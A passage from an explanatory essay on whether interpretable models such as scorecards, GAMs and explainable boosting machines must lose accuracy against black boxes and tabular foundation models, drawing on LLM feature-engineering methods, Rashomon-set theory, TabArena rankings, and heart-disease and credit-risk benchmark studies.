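*LATTEArena*, by Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), reviews 15 methods that work this way. A program writes a prompt that typically describes the prediction task and the columns, and may include a few rows of data and the results of earlier attempts. The language model replies with a new feature, written as a formula, a rule or code. The program adds the feature to the table, retrains the predictive model and measures the error on held-back rows. In eight of the 15 methods, the program keeps the feature only if the error has fallen, and then asks for another.

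A language model might suggest a few dozen sensible features, whereas a blind search has to test thousands of candidates. The program still tests every suggestion on the same held-back rows, so a feature can still score well by chance.

*Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (2023) introduced the first widely noticed method, CAAFE. The paper reports these AUCs for eight data sets, with features that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 proposed:

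| Data set | No new features | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.882 |
| Jungle chess | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.945 |
| Breast-w | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Cmc | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Credit-g | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| Eucalyptus | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| Diabetes | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Airlines | 0.621 | 0.619 | 0.620 |

With GPT-4, the scores on six of the eight data sets changed by less than 0.003. The large improvement came on the balance scale data set, where the answer depends on multiplying each weight by its distance from the pivot. Anyone who knows how a lever works can guess this from the column names, but GPT-3.5 evidently got no benefit from them. The size of the gain is very uncertain, because the scores on this data set had a standard deviation of almost 0.3 across repetitions.

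These figures could be misleading in either direction. The data sets are public and some are decades old, so GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of them, and it may have taken useful features from those descriptions instead of working them out. It couldn't do that with a bank's private table. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and more capable models may do better again. CAAFE also selected features that suited TabPFN, a black box that can already detect many patterns without them. A logistic regression could gain more from an added ratio or product, but the results in the table don't measure that.

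Later methods search more widely. Some explore a branching tree of ideas, and others keep a population of good features and have the language model rewrite them. One, OCTree, gives the language model the rules of a decision tree fitted to the data, to indicate which columns and thresholds matter. Others use a second language model to criticise the suggestions of the first. Hao and colleagues find diminishing returns as these searches become more elaborate and expensive. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), by contrast, argues that existing methods lack a principled way to search.

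It is hard to say which method is strongest because the published gains are not comparable. Hao and colleagues criticize the original papers for using different data sets, predictive models and language models, and for measuring accuracy but ignoring cost and reliability. *LATTEArena* tests 24 configurations under the same conditions to address this.

Features from a language model, such as "debt divided by monthly income", are likely to be readable because they start from the meaning of the columns. But a search that rewards only lower error does not favor simple formulas. Several of the 15 methods write features in a compact notation for chaining operations, which makes it easy to build long formulas like those from genetic programming. Two others, FeatLLM and FREEFORM, create several sets of features, train a separate model on each and combine the predictions, so a loan officer has several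 models to read even if every feature is clear. A bank that wants a scorecard would have to limit the length of the formulas and the number of new columns, and accept any resulting loss of accuracy.

Hao and colleagues note that this line of work has grown into data-science workflows that an AI agent runs from start to finish. Such agents could change the labour claim more than better feature suggestions would. An agent that could match cables to manholes, as the New York team did, would save time regardless of which model was used afterwards. But it would also make many small decisions about which records to match or correct, and someone would have to check those decisions before relying on the model, even if its curves were easy to read.

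## What it means to say that accuracy and interpretability trade off

An explainable boosting machine that a computer can fit in four minutes saves a bank a lot of work. Whether it also counts against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy depends on what one means by a trade-off. People use the word for at least three claims:

- The *in-principle claim*: the best readable model for a problem is always less accurate than the best model of any kind.
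- The *fixed-table claim*: when analysts fit readable and unreadable models to the same table, the readable ones tend to predict worse.
- The *equal-effort claim*: for the same amount of human work, a team that insists on a readable model gets a less accurate one.

The claim that accuracy and interpretability always trade off in principle is false. If each late payment doubles the odds of default and nothing else on record matters, the most accurate possible model is a logistic regression on the number of late payments, which is easy to interpret. The weaker claim that they trade off in most real problems is hard to test because nobody knows the most accurate possible model for a real problem.

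Breiman's comparison of forests with CART trees on ten data sets supports the fixed-table claim for those two programs, but is poor evidence about the best possible tree. Rudin cites a contrary case from the comments published with Breiman's essay. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, had a scorecard that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights, and none of his attempts to add interactions improved the scorecard. Breiman dismissed this as an exception. Neither one data set nor ten can settle what tends to happen. The exchange also leaves the equal-effort claim open, because a comparison of errors doesn't measure how many hours each model took.

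Even for one bank, some of the three claims can be true and others false. Suppose a team spends three months building bands and ratios, and its scorecard matches a boosted model that took an afternoon to fit. A readable model can then do as well as that black box, but the equal-effort claim is still true. Whether the fixed-table claim is true depends on whether the new columns count as part of the table.

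### The argument from constraint

The simplest argument for a trade-off needs no data. Readable models are some of the models a bank could use, so the best of them can't beat the best of all:

lowest error of any readable model ≥ lowest error of any model

This holds for every definition of "readable". Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) can therefore leave interpretability undefined in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* and treat the demand for it as a constraint that rules some models out.

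However, the inequality allows a tie. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes the drawback of interpretable models as a loss of *expressivity*, the range of patterns a kind of model can represent. A loss of expressivity is easier to defend than a loss of accuracy, because the extra patterns may not exist in the bank's data.

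### Learning from a limited table

The inequality also compares models that nobody uses. The bank uses whatever its algorithm learned from 10,000 loans, which is rarely the best member of any class. The error of a learned model has three parts:

total error = noise + approximation error + estimation error

*Noise* is the error that would remain even if the recorded features were used as well as possible, because unexpected events such as a job loss or a lottery win affect whether borrowers repay. *Approximation error* is the extra error of the best model in the chosen class. *Estimation error* is the further error that arises because the bank learns from a limited number of loans and so misses that best model. (Dziugaite and colleagues count noise as part of the approximation error.) A constraint raises the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, but it can lower the estimation error.

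Suppose the bank wants to predict how many days late a borrower's next payment will be, and measures error as the average squared miss. Even a perfect model would typically be off by 10 days, so the noise is 10² = 100. A readable model sorts borrowers into 10 equal groups and predicts each group's past average. A detailed model uses 500 smaller groups that capture everything the records can tell, so its approximation error is zero. Ignoring the finer differences gives the readable model an approximation error of 2. The average of a group of *m* loans has a squared error of about noise/*m*, which makes the

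estimation error = noise × number of groups / number of loans

| Loans | Noise | Total error, 10 groups | Total error, 500 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 + 2 + 1 = 103 | 100 + 0 + 50 = 150 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 + 2 + 0.1 = 102.1 | 100 + 0 + 5 = 105 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 + 2 + 0.01 = 102.01 | 100 + 0 + 0.5 = 100.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 + 2 + 0.01 = 12.01 | 10 + 0 + 0.5 = 10.5 |

The readable model is more accurate until the bank has about 24,500 loans. With 1,000 loans, each of the 500 groups has only two, and their average is nearly useless. The last row shows that less noise also favours the detailed model, because estimating an average accurately then takes fewer loans.

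*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on linear rules that give every feature the same weight. These rules can outperform rules with fitted weights when there is so little data that the errors in the fitted weights are larger than the real differences in the features' importance.

The example understates how well real black boxes control estimation error. An analyst wouldn't leave 500 averages of two loans each unadjusted. Boosting takes small steps, forests average over many trees, and analysts choose the settings by cross-validation. These methods reduce estimation error without making the model readable. Lin and colleagues note that models with extremely many parameters can sometimes predict well. A tabular foundation model fits none of its parameters to the bank's loans, so one can't infer its estimation error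 from its size. Constraints help when data are scarce and noisy, but interpretability is only one source of constraints.

Dziugaite and colleagues add another reason why readable models may do badly when outcomes are nearly predictable. Learning theory gives upper limits on estimation error that depend on a class's *capacity*, roughly how many different patterns it can fit. If even the best model in the class makes a fair number of mistakes, the limit is proportional to the square root of the ratio of capacity to cases. If the best model makes almost none, the limit is proportional to the ratio itself. With 10,000 cases and leaving out constants, a readable class with a capacity of 10 that can't get close to zero error has a limit of √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.03, while a larger class with a capacity of 100 that can has a limit of 100/10,000 = 0.01. The larger class therefore has both a more accurate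 best model and a lower limit on estimation error.

### What new columns change

All of this assumes a fixed set of features. Lin and colleagues point out that a model is linear only in a particular set of features, so changing the set changes which models count as linear. A logistic regression with an added column can still express every model it could before, because the new column can have a weight of zero. Its approximation error therefore can't rise and may fall a lot.

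Suppose an analyst in the payments example notices that it matters whether a loan is in the currency of the borrower's income, and adds a column for this. The new column splits each of the 10 groups in two and cuts the approximation error from 2 to 0.3. With 10,000 loans, the total error falls from 102.1 to 100 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 100.5, against 105 for the detailed model. With 100,000 loans, the detailed model was ahead before the column was added, but now the readable model is, at 100.3 against 100.5. We can therefore infer little about the gap after feature engineering from a gap measured on the original columns.

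In the extreme case, one of a linear model's features is a black box's own prediction, and the linear model can match the black box by copying it. Comparing the two is then meaningless, so claims about readable models only make sense if the features have to be readable too.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which extra columns make a rule easy to learn but hard to read. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady job and low debt, or savings and no late payments, or a guarantor and a small loan. The same rule can be written as eight tests, all of which an applicant must pass. Each test joins one condition from each pair with "or", as in "steady job or savings or guarantor". With 20 yes–no facts, there are 40 possible conditions, since each fact may be true or false, and 40³ = 64,000 such tests. If past decisions followed a rule of this kind without exception, a computer can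 add a column to the data for every test and quickly find a combination that fits, but the result may be a list of hundreds of tests. Finding a rule in the original three-part form is much harder, and most computer scientists believe that no method does it quickly in every case.

Here the readable model is exactly as accurate as the unreadable one but takes far more computing to find. This is the kind of extra effort the equal-effort claim describes, but in computer time rather than working hours. But this is a worst-case result, and Rudin reports that modern programs find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

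### The price of interpretability

To put a number on the trade-off, one needs a measure of interpretability as well as of error. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, base theirs on the idea that people take in a model one piece at a time. A linear model grows by one changed weight per step and a tree by one split. Their measure adds up the errors of all the models along the way:

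interpretability loss = γ × (error after step 1) + γ² × (error after step 2) + …

The analyst chooses γ. A large value favours models with few steps, and a small value favours models whose first steps predict well. If several routes lead to the same model, the one with the lowest loss counts.

Bertsimas and colleagues give a toy example that predicts a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled. The best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with an error of 0.25. The weight term alone predicts that heavier children are younger, and its error is 4.74, worse than the 2.04 of a model with no features. The height term alone has an error of 1.13, so it is better to explain the formula starting with height. The measure can also distinguish between models that look equally simple. Bertsimas and colleagues show two trees for classifying irises that both have three splits and make two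 mistakes, but only one has a first split that is useful by itself.

The *price of interpretability* is the rise in error as the allowed interpretability loss falls. In data on test scores in Californian schools, a linear model with one feature, the share of pupils with subsidised lunches, had an error of 0.122. Four steps reduced the error to 0.097: adding district income, the share of pupils learning English and spending per pupil, and correcting the weight on lunches. The lowest error of any linear model on the ten available features was 0.095, so stopping at four features raises the error by only 0.002.

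However, Bertsimas and colleagues measure error on the same data they use to fit the models. A less constrained model never fits that data worse, so their measure can't show an interpretable model being more accurate. In the payments example with 10,000 loans, the detailed model would fit the past loans better but predict new ones worse. The school example also compares linear models only with each other, so it measures the accuracy lost by leaving out features, not by giving up a black box.

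### Many good models

Rudin and her collaborators argue that interpretable models can generally come close to the best model's accuracy, and usually do. Their argument starts from the *Rashomon set*, which contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the lowest. If the best model is wrong about 20% of past loans and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model of that kind that is wrong about 21% or fewer. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. He argued that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so a model that fits well need not match the process that produced the data. Rudin draws the more hopeful conclusion that if many different models are good, some of them are probably interpretable.

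Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, begin with an artificial case. Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, 1% of them are good, and the simple models are a random sample of the whole. Then 526 simple models are enough for a 99% probability that the best of them does nearly as well as the best of all 100,000. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. In practice, interpretable models are not a random sample, because they share traits such as having few features or no interactions. If the outcome depends on a complicated interaction, they may all be bad.

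Their more realistic theorem replaces random sampling with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model's predictions must change its error only slightly. Under these conditions, a large enough Rashomon set must contain simple models. The first condition assumes much of what one wants to know. Mathematicians have proved that many simple classes can approximate complex ones, but often only with a very large number of pieces. For example, Semenova, Rudin and Parr list a result for functions that are constant within each cell of a grid, much like a decision tree. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*), where *N* is the number of cells and *d* the number of features. With 10 features, halving that error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many cells, and nobody could read a tree with that many leaves. The three authors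 acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

### Why noise might help

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why so many real tables might have large Rashomon sets. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. If a model is wrong about 10% of cases, the variance per case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then flips 20% of the labels, the model is wrong about 26%, and the variance rises to 0.19.
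2. Greater variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data.
3. An analyst who uses cross-validation notices this and switches to a simpler class of models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets, cross-validation did select shallower trees.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one. They found this on all 19 data sets they examined, using trees of different depths and linear models with different numbers of features.

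With so many good models to choose from, they argue, an even simpler one is likely to be among them.

The first two steps are sound, but the fourth proves less than it may seem to, because it compares each model with the best *in its own class*. Trees with a single split could have a large Rashomon set because they are all equally poor. Only the third step connects the simple class to the complex one. In that step, the analyst finds that simpler models do at least as well on held-back data, which is an observation about particular tables.

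A simpler model is also not necessarily readable. Semenova and colleagues report that noise reduces the best number of trees in a boosted model, but a bank that goes from 1,000 deep trees to 400 still has a black box. Their proof for decision trees assumes that every leaf of every good tree has a clear majority. With 10,000 loans and a margin of 1%, each leaf would have to classify at least 100 more loans correctly than incorrectly. They consider this assumption typical in practice, and say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Most of their results measure only whether predictions are right or wrong, but a bank that sets interest rates needs accurate probabilities.

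Rudin limits the argument to noisy outcomes. Image recognition has little noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there may be far fewer good models. Large neural networks dominate there and in language. In July 2025 she wrote that such networks had made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". That is too strong as a general statement about tabular data, because tabular foundation models are large neural networks and now lead the standard benchmarks. She could still be right about the noisiest tables, where any lead may be tiny.

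### Testing for a good simple model

Rudin and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb for recognizing a large Rashomon set. If several very different algorithms all perform about equally well, the set is probably large. This check takes little effort, and if a large set makes a good simple model likely, it can help an analyst judge whether a long search for a scorecard is likely to succeed.

Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, develop a formal test of whether a simple class of models contains any model as good as the best from a complex class. In the practical version, an analyst fits one model from each class, compares their errors on held-out rows, and rejects the simple class if its model is worse by more than chance would explain. Because the fitted model has to stand in for its whole class, Cecil and Mentch require its error to approach the lowest the class can achieve as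 the data grow, which they call a strong condition. CART doesn't guarantee this, so a bad result for a CART tree would not justify rejecting decision trees as a class. Another version avoids the problem by testing every model in the class, but this could take an enormous amount of computation. If the test fails to reject the simple class, there may have been too few rows to detect a real difference.

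Others want to choose among good models during training. Large networks can perform equally well with different internal mechanisms, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that restricts which mechanisms can result. Having many good models also means that refitting can produce one with a quite different structure, a drawback that *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) considers unavoidable.

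### What to put on the other axis

Error has standard measures, but interpretability doesn't, and different measures can put the same models in a different order. Here are three hypothetical credit models:

| Model | Numbers stored | Features used | Steps to score one applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 40 features | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| GAM with five curves of 100 levels each | 501 | 5 | 5 |
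| Balanced tree with 1,024 leaves | 2,047 | 4 | 10 |

The logistic regression stores the fewest numbers, the tree uses the fewest features, and the GAM takes the least work to score an applicant. A chart of accuracy against interpretability could slope up or down depending on which of these it used to measure interpretability.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) instead counts a function as interpretable if its complexity is below a chosen limit. In theory, a function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, but no general method can calculate that length, so one has to approximate it. Short programs also aren't always easy to understand. For example, a few lines of code can generate numbers that look random.

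People's answers about models don't follow the usual categories, though asking them seems a more direct way to measure interpretability. Garouani and colleagues describe a study of public-policy applications in which models usually called interpretable were not inherently more explainable. In the bicycle-rental study, even self-described experts often misread an EBM-style model's heat maps. People's ratings of how clear a model feels could also differ from their scores on such tests.

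Interpretability also depends on a model's form. A thousand one-split trees make the same predictions as the GAM they add up to, but only the GAM is easy to read. Dziugaite and colleagues allow for this by judging representations of models as well as their predictions, but they assume that someone can give a yes-or-no verdict on each representation without looking at the training data. Their theory doesn't cover doctors who accept a pneumonia model only after checking its asthma curve, because those doctors break that assumption.

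*Disciplining Deliberation* points out that people don't usually want interpretability for its own sake. A bank that wants applicants to be able to contest refusals may prefer the tree, while a regulator checking the effect of age may prefer the GAM. Choosing the interpretability measure by its purpose would at least stop researchers from picking whichever gives the slope they expected.

### How simple is too simple

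On any of these measures, simplifying a model far enough will eventually make it worse. A model with no features, for example, can only give everyone the same risk. Rudin accepts that a trade-off will clearly emerge if one compares only overly simple models with overly complex ones. She counts GAMs and optimised trees that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple models. She says that many noisy problems need more complexity than a linear model provides, "but not much more".

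Semenova, Rudin and Parr found a similar pattern on 52 data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. On every data set, the training error fell as the models became more complex, then levelled off. The error for the Californian schools also fell from 0.122 with one feature to 0.097 with four, and was 0.095 at best. The practical disagreement is about whether the error levels off before or after the model becomes too complex for people to follow. Curves like these can't resolve this disagreement alone, because they don't include forests, boosted trees or foundation models, any of which might have lowered the error further.

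## How large the gap is when measured

To measure the accuracy gap between a readable model and a black box, researchers have to fit both to the same tables and test them on held-back rows. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models this way on 20 benchmark data sets. They searched for good settings for every model, which took 68,500 runs in all, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data.

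The study's result refutes a strict trade-off, in which only a black box can be accurate. Black boxes could still be slightly more accurate on average, or much more accurate on a few tabular datasets. The study dates from September 2024, before the tabular foundation models that now lead the benchmarks.

The size of the gap also depends on which readable model a study tests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real data sets. It included no black boxes, so it doesn't measure the gap, but it shows which readable models belong in a fair comparison. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit the data, did best on numeric outcomes, while no method was reliably ahead on yes-or-no outcomes. A study whose only readable model is a straight-line formula can therefore make the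 gap look much wider than necessary, at least for numeric outcomes. The paper also found that models designed to be as sparse as possible took much longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax".

### Fifty-one tables

The best current evidence that includes both kinds of model comes from *TabArena*, a public leaderboard. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built it from 51 data sets, which they selected from 1,053 in 13 earlier benchmarks. They removed duplicates, very small tables, tables with data leaks that nobody could fix, and tables generated by a formula. This last rule excludes artificial puzzles like monks-problems-1, on which the gap can be enormous for reasons that rarely apply to data like a bank's. Older comparisons that used the rejected data sets deserve some caution.

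TabArena gives every model the columns with only standard automatic preparation, so it tests the fixed-table claim. It runs most models with default settings and with 200 random settings. The strongest version of a model usually combines the predictions from several of these settings.

TabArena ranks the models by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Each pair of models competes on every data set, and the one with the lower error wins. The ratings are chosen so that

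expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

where the lead is the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, or 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full leaderboard from October 2026, which had 99 entries. The table shows the top entry, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular with default settings, and the tuned and combined versions of four older models, including the boosting program CatBoost.

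| Model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 70% | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

The top of the list changes quickly. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) uses the leaderboard of 16 November, where another foundation model, LimiX-2-1016, leads with a score of about 1,998.

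The EBM is ahead of the random forest, the black box to which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction when he described the Occam dilemma. Even an EBM with default settings (1,192) rates slightly higher than a tuned forest. People might now regard the dilemma as solved for tables if black boxes had stopped improving in 2001, but CatBoost leads the EBM by 146 points and Kumo-Tabular leads it by 703.

Extra tuning can't explain the larger lead, since Kumo-Tabular had none and the EBM had a lot. The equal-effort claim may not weaken as readable models become easier to fit, because an EBM and a foundation model both take very little human work.

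Two details of the set-up affect the readable models' ratings. The linear model received no hand-engineered features, such as age bands or weights of evidence. The EBM entry is a combination of several EBMs, because TabArena by default trains eight copies of a model on different parts of the training data and combines them, and the tuned entry also mixes different settings. A single EBM would probably rate somewhat lower, but the combination isn't quite as readable. For a numeric outcome, the average of several EBMs is still a sum of curves and heat maps, though there may be many more heat maps. For a categorical outcome, averaging their probabilities doesn't produce such a sum, because the curves add up on the log-odds scale.

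### Many wins, small margins

A rating of this kind reflects how often a model wins, but not by how much. If one model's AUC is higher than another's by 0.004 on average, and this lead varies from table to table along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002, the better model wins about 98% of the time. That is how often Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM. Yet the weaker model in this example ranks only four fewer pairs in a thousand correctly, on average. Small leads can be this steady because both models are tested on the same rows, so an unusually hard batch lowers both scores.

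The last column of the table gives each model's *improvability*, the percentage by which its error would have to fall to match the best entry on a data set, averaged over the data sets. It is 20.6% for the EBM and 16.7% for CatBoost. If the best entry's error on a data set is set at 100, Kumo-Tabular's error is about 105, CatBoost's about 120, the EBM's about 126 and the linear model's about 151. The EBM's error is therefore about 5% higher than CatBoost's.

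For yes–no outcomes, the error is one minus the AUC. If Kumo-Tabular, the best foundation model, had an AUC of 0.900 on some table and the average percentages for classification applied there, CatBoost would have an AUC of about 0.884, the EBM 0.879 and logistic regression 0.861. This conversion is rough, because individual tables differ from the average, and the average includes tasks with more than two classes, which TabArena scores differently. But it shows the size of the gap better than "98% of the time" does. Out of 1,000 pairs of one "yes" case and one "no" case, the EBM would put about 20 fewer in the right order than Kumo-Tabular, and about 5 fewer than CatBoost.

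Whether that matters depends on the use. A large lender might make a lot of money from two pairs in a hundred, but in a hospital the harm from a faulty asthma term might outweigh the benefit of those two pairs.

### Yes–no outcomes and amounts

The averages don't show that results differ between the 38 tables used to predict a category and the 13 used to predict a number.

| Model | Elo, categories | Improvability, categories | Elo, numbers | Improvability, numbers |
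|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 19.0% | 1,521 | 10.2% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Random forest | 1,185 | 25.0% | 1,183 | 15.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

CatBoost should beat the EBM on 64% of the classification tasks and 89% of the numeric ones, and its margin is also larger on the numeric tasks. The linear model's error on the numeric tasks is about 60% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. The numeric ratings are quite uncertain because they come from only 13 tables. The 95% interval for the EBM extends about 190 points below its rating, but the linear model is clearly last.

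The foundation model Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 1,245 points when predicting numbers and by 619 when predicting categories. Yet the EBM's error is about 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's in both cases. The two kinds of error are on different scales, so these percentages are only loosely comparable. Kumo-Tabular wins more consistently when it predicts numbers, but not obviously by a larger margin.

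Noise is a likely reason. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on luck, and a yes-or-no outcome gives little information about how close the borrower came to defaulting. A measured amount usually carries more information per row, so a flexible model can pick up finer patterns and a better model is less likely to lose by chance.

### Heart attacks in a telephone survey

In a 2026 study of one very large dataset, the gap almost vanishes. The data come from a telephone health survey that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run every year. Researchers have used the survey to build many models that screen for heart disease, with published AUCs clustering around 0.89. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, suspected that much of this performance came from features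 that reveal whether a respondent has heart disease.

The study used 442,067 people's answers to the 2022 survey, of whom 25,108 reported having had a heart attack. Before any models were fitted, 39 features were sorted by their risk of leakage. The two that looked worst were whether the person had been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease and whether they had ever had a chest CT scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack, so a model that uses these features may only be detecting what followed the heart attack.

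Bin Tareaf and colleagues then trained ten models, each on five random splits of the data. Each split used 60% of the people for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. They did this with all 39 features, without the two suspicious ones, and with only 15 that people can report themselves without a clinician. The table shows the average AUCs of eight of the models. The other two, another boosting program and a logistic regression with curves, had AUCs in the same range.

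| Model | All 39 features | Without the two leaks | 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 | 0.8178 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| TabPFN version 2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
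| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

Removing two features lowered every model's score by about 0.05. Afterwards, the choice of model made a difference of at most 0.0045, less than a tenth as much. With all 39 features the models were even closer together, at most 0.0028 apart, so the first column doesn't support Bin Tareaf and colleagues' statement that the removal "collapsed" them into a narrow band. The leak inflated all the scores about equally, and neither created nor hid a difference between readable and unreadable models.

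Other decisions about the data also mattered more than the choice of model. Dropping a past stroke as well lowered the AUCs by about another 0.008. Adding artificial cases to the training data, a popular remedy for rare outcomes, reduced the AUC from 0.843 to 0.809.

In the study's formal test, which counted differences of up to 0.005 as negligible, the EBM was as good as each of the nine other models. All the models score within that margin of each other, so the test mostly confirms what the table already shows. More strikingly, plain logistic regression, with no bands or added curves, came within 0.0035 of the best model. Some of the feature engineering was already built into the survey, which records age in categories and asks people to grade their general health. With 265,240 people in the training data, every model also had plenty of examples. The near-tie therefore suggests that a more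 flexible model could find very little more in these answers.

AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model can do well on it and still give misleading probabilities. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues fitted the readable model, an EBM, without giving extra weight to the rare heart attacks, its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with about one point for the two foundation models. The EBM also scored the 88,413 people in the test data in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

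Whether angina counts as a leak depends on what the model is for, because angina can come years before a heart attack and a doctor who knows about it would want the model to use it. The foundation models tested were also not the latest, and TabPFN version 2 was given only samples of 10,000 people at a time. Newer models such as Kumo-Tabular might have predicted better than TabICL, though nothing in the table suggests much room for improvement.

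### Loan defaults

Results on credit data are similar, with a slightly wider gap. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 classifiers on 14 loan data sets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, the largest recent comparison. The data sets range from 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers, and two of them are not public. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764. CatBoost, the best of the older kinds of model, averaged 0.750, although it had been tuned and TabPFN-3 had not.

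Here too, counting wins exaggerates the lead. Each of the 14 data sets had five test portions, which gives 70 comparisons. TabPFN-3 was the best of all 33 models in 25 of them and CatBoost in four, but a bank that switched from CatBoost to TabPFN-3 would put only about 1.4 more pairs in a hundred in the right order.

The 33 models don't include a GAM, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy a good interpretable model would lose. Its logistic regression also differs from the scorecard a lender would build, because the numeric columns weren't grouped into bands and the program combined the columns of any table with more than 99 into at most 99 new ones. Sudjianto and Burakov found scorecards and constrained boosted trees within 0.02 of each other on their data. If that held on these tables too, a scorecard would trail the best foundation model by a few hundredths of AUC at most. This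 is a guess based on two different studies, and it should be tested directly.

Logistic regression predicted the overall default rate more accurately than the leaders did. Across the data sets, its average predicted rate was within 0.08 percentage points of the true one. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 data sets, by 1.42 points on average, and CatBoost predicted 1.27 points too many on average. Logistic regression has a built-in advantage here, because the usual fitting method makes the average prediction equal the actual rate in the training data. Baesens and colleagues point out that underestimating defaults matters little if a bank only wants to rank applicants, but is a serious concern if it uses the model to manage the risk of its whole portfolio. A bank that noticed the error could correct much of it by adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

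The foundation models had a larger lead in predicting what share of a defaulted loan the bank would lose. On average across seven data sets, TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation in losses and CatBoost explained 49%. Because this outcome is a number, the result fits the pattern on TabArena, at least for the gap between foundation models and boosted trees.

### Tables with a wide gap

The small gaps so far come from tables about people, where the columns are already meaningful and the outcome is an uncertain yes or no. Logistic regression was much further behind XGBoost on Elhadri and colleagues' tables of forest types and hand gestures, where chance plays little part in the outcome. The type of forest on a patch of land depends on its elevation, slope and soil in a complicated way, so a model that can represent that relationship predicts better.

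Linear models also trail on BeyondArena, a second large benchmark. It has 142 data sets, 27 of them with more than 100,000 rows, compared with only two of TabArena's 51. Cheng and colleagues' copy of its leaderboard has no EBM, but it has a tuned linear model. Kumo-Tabular should beat that model on 93% of the classification tasks and 98% of the numeric ones. The linear model's error would have to fall by 31% on the classification tasks to match the best entry, but by only 24% on the numeric ones.

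Interactions among many features should produce the widest gap. Neuralk-AI built an artificial table with eight yes–no features in which the label depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, then reversed 5% of the labels. No single feature or pair of features helps predict the label, so a GAM or an EBM with pairwise terms would be right about half the time. The company's own foundation model, Seldon, reached 95.4%, which is as high as the reversed labels allow.

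Kumo-Tabular scored only 67.4% on this table, and most of the other foundation models did worse. Yet Kumo-Tabular rates higher than Seldon on TabArena's real tables, so patterns like this one can't matter much there, and the best black boxes must be picking up more ordinary ones.

### A separate linear rule for every case

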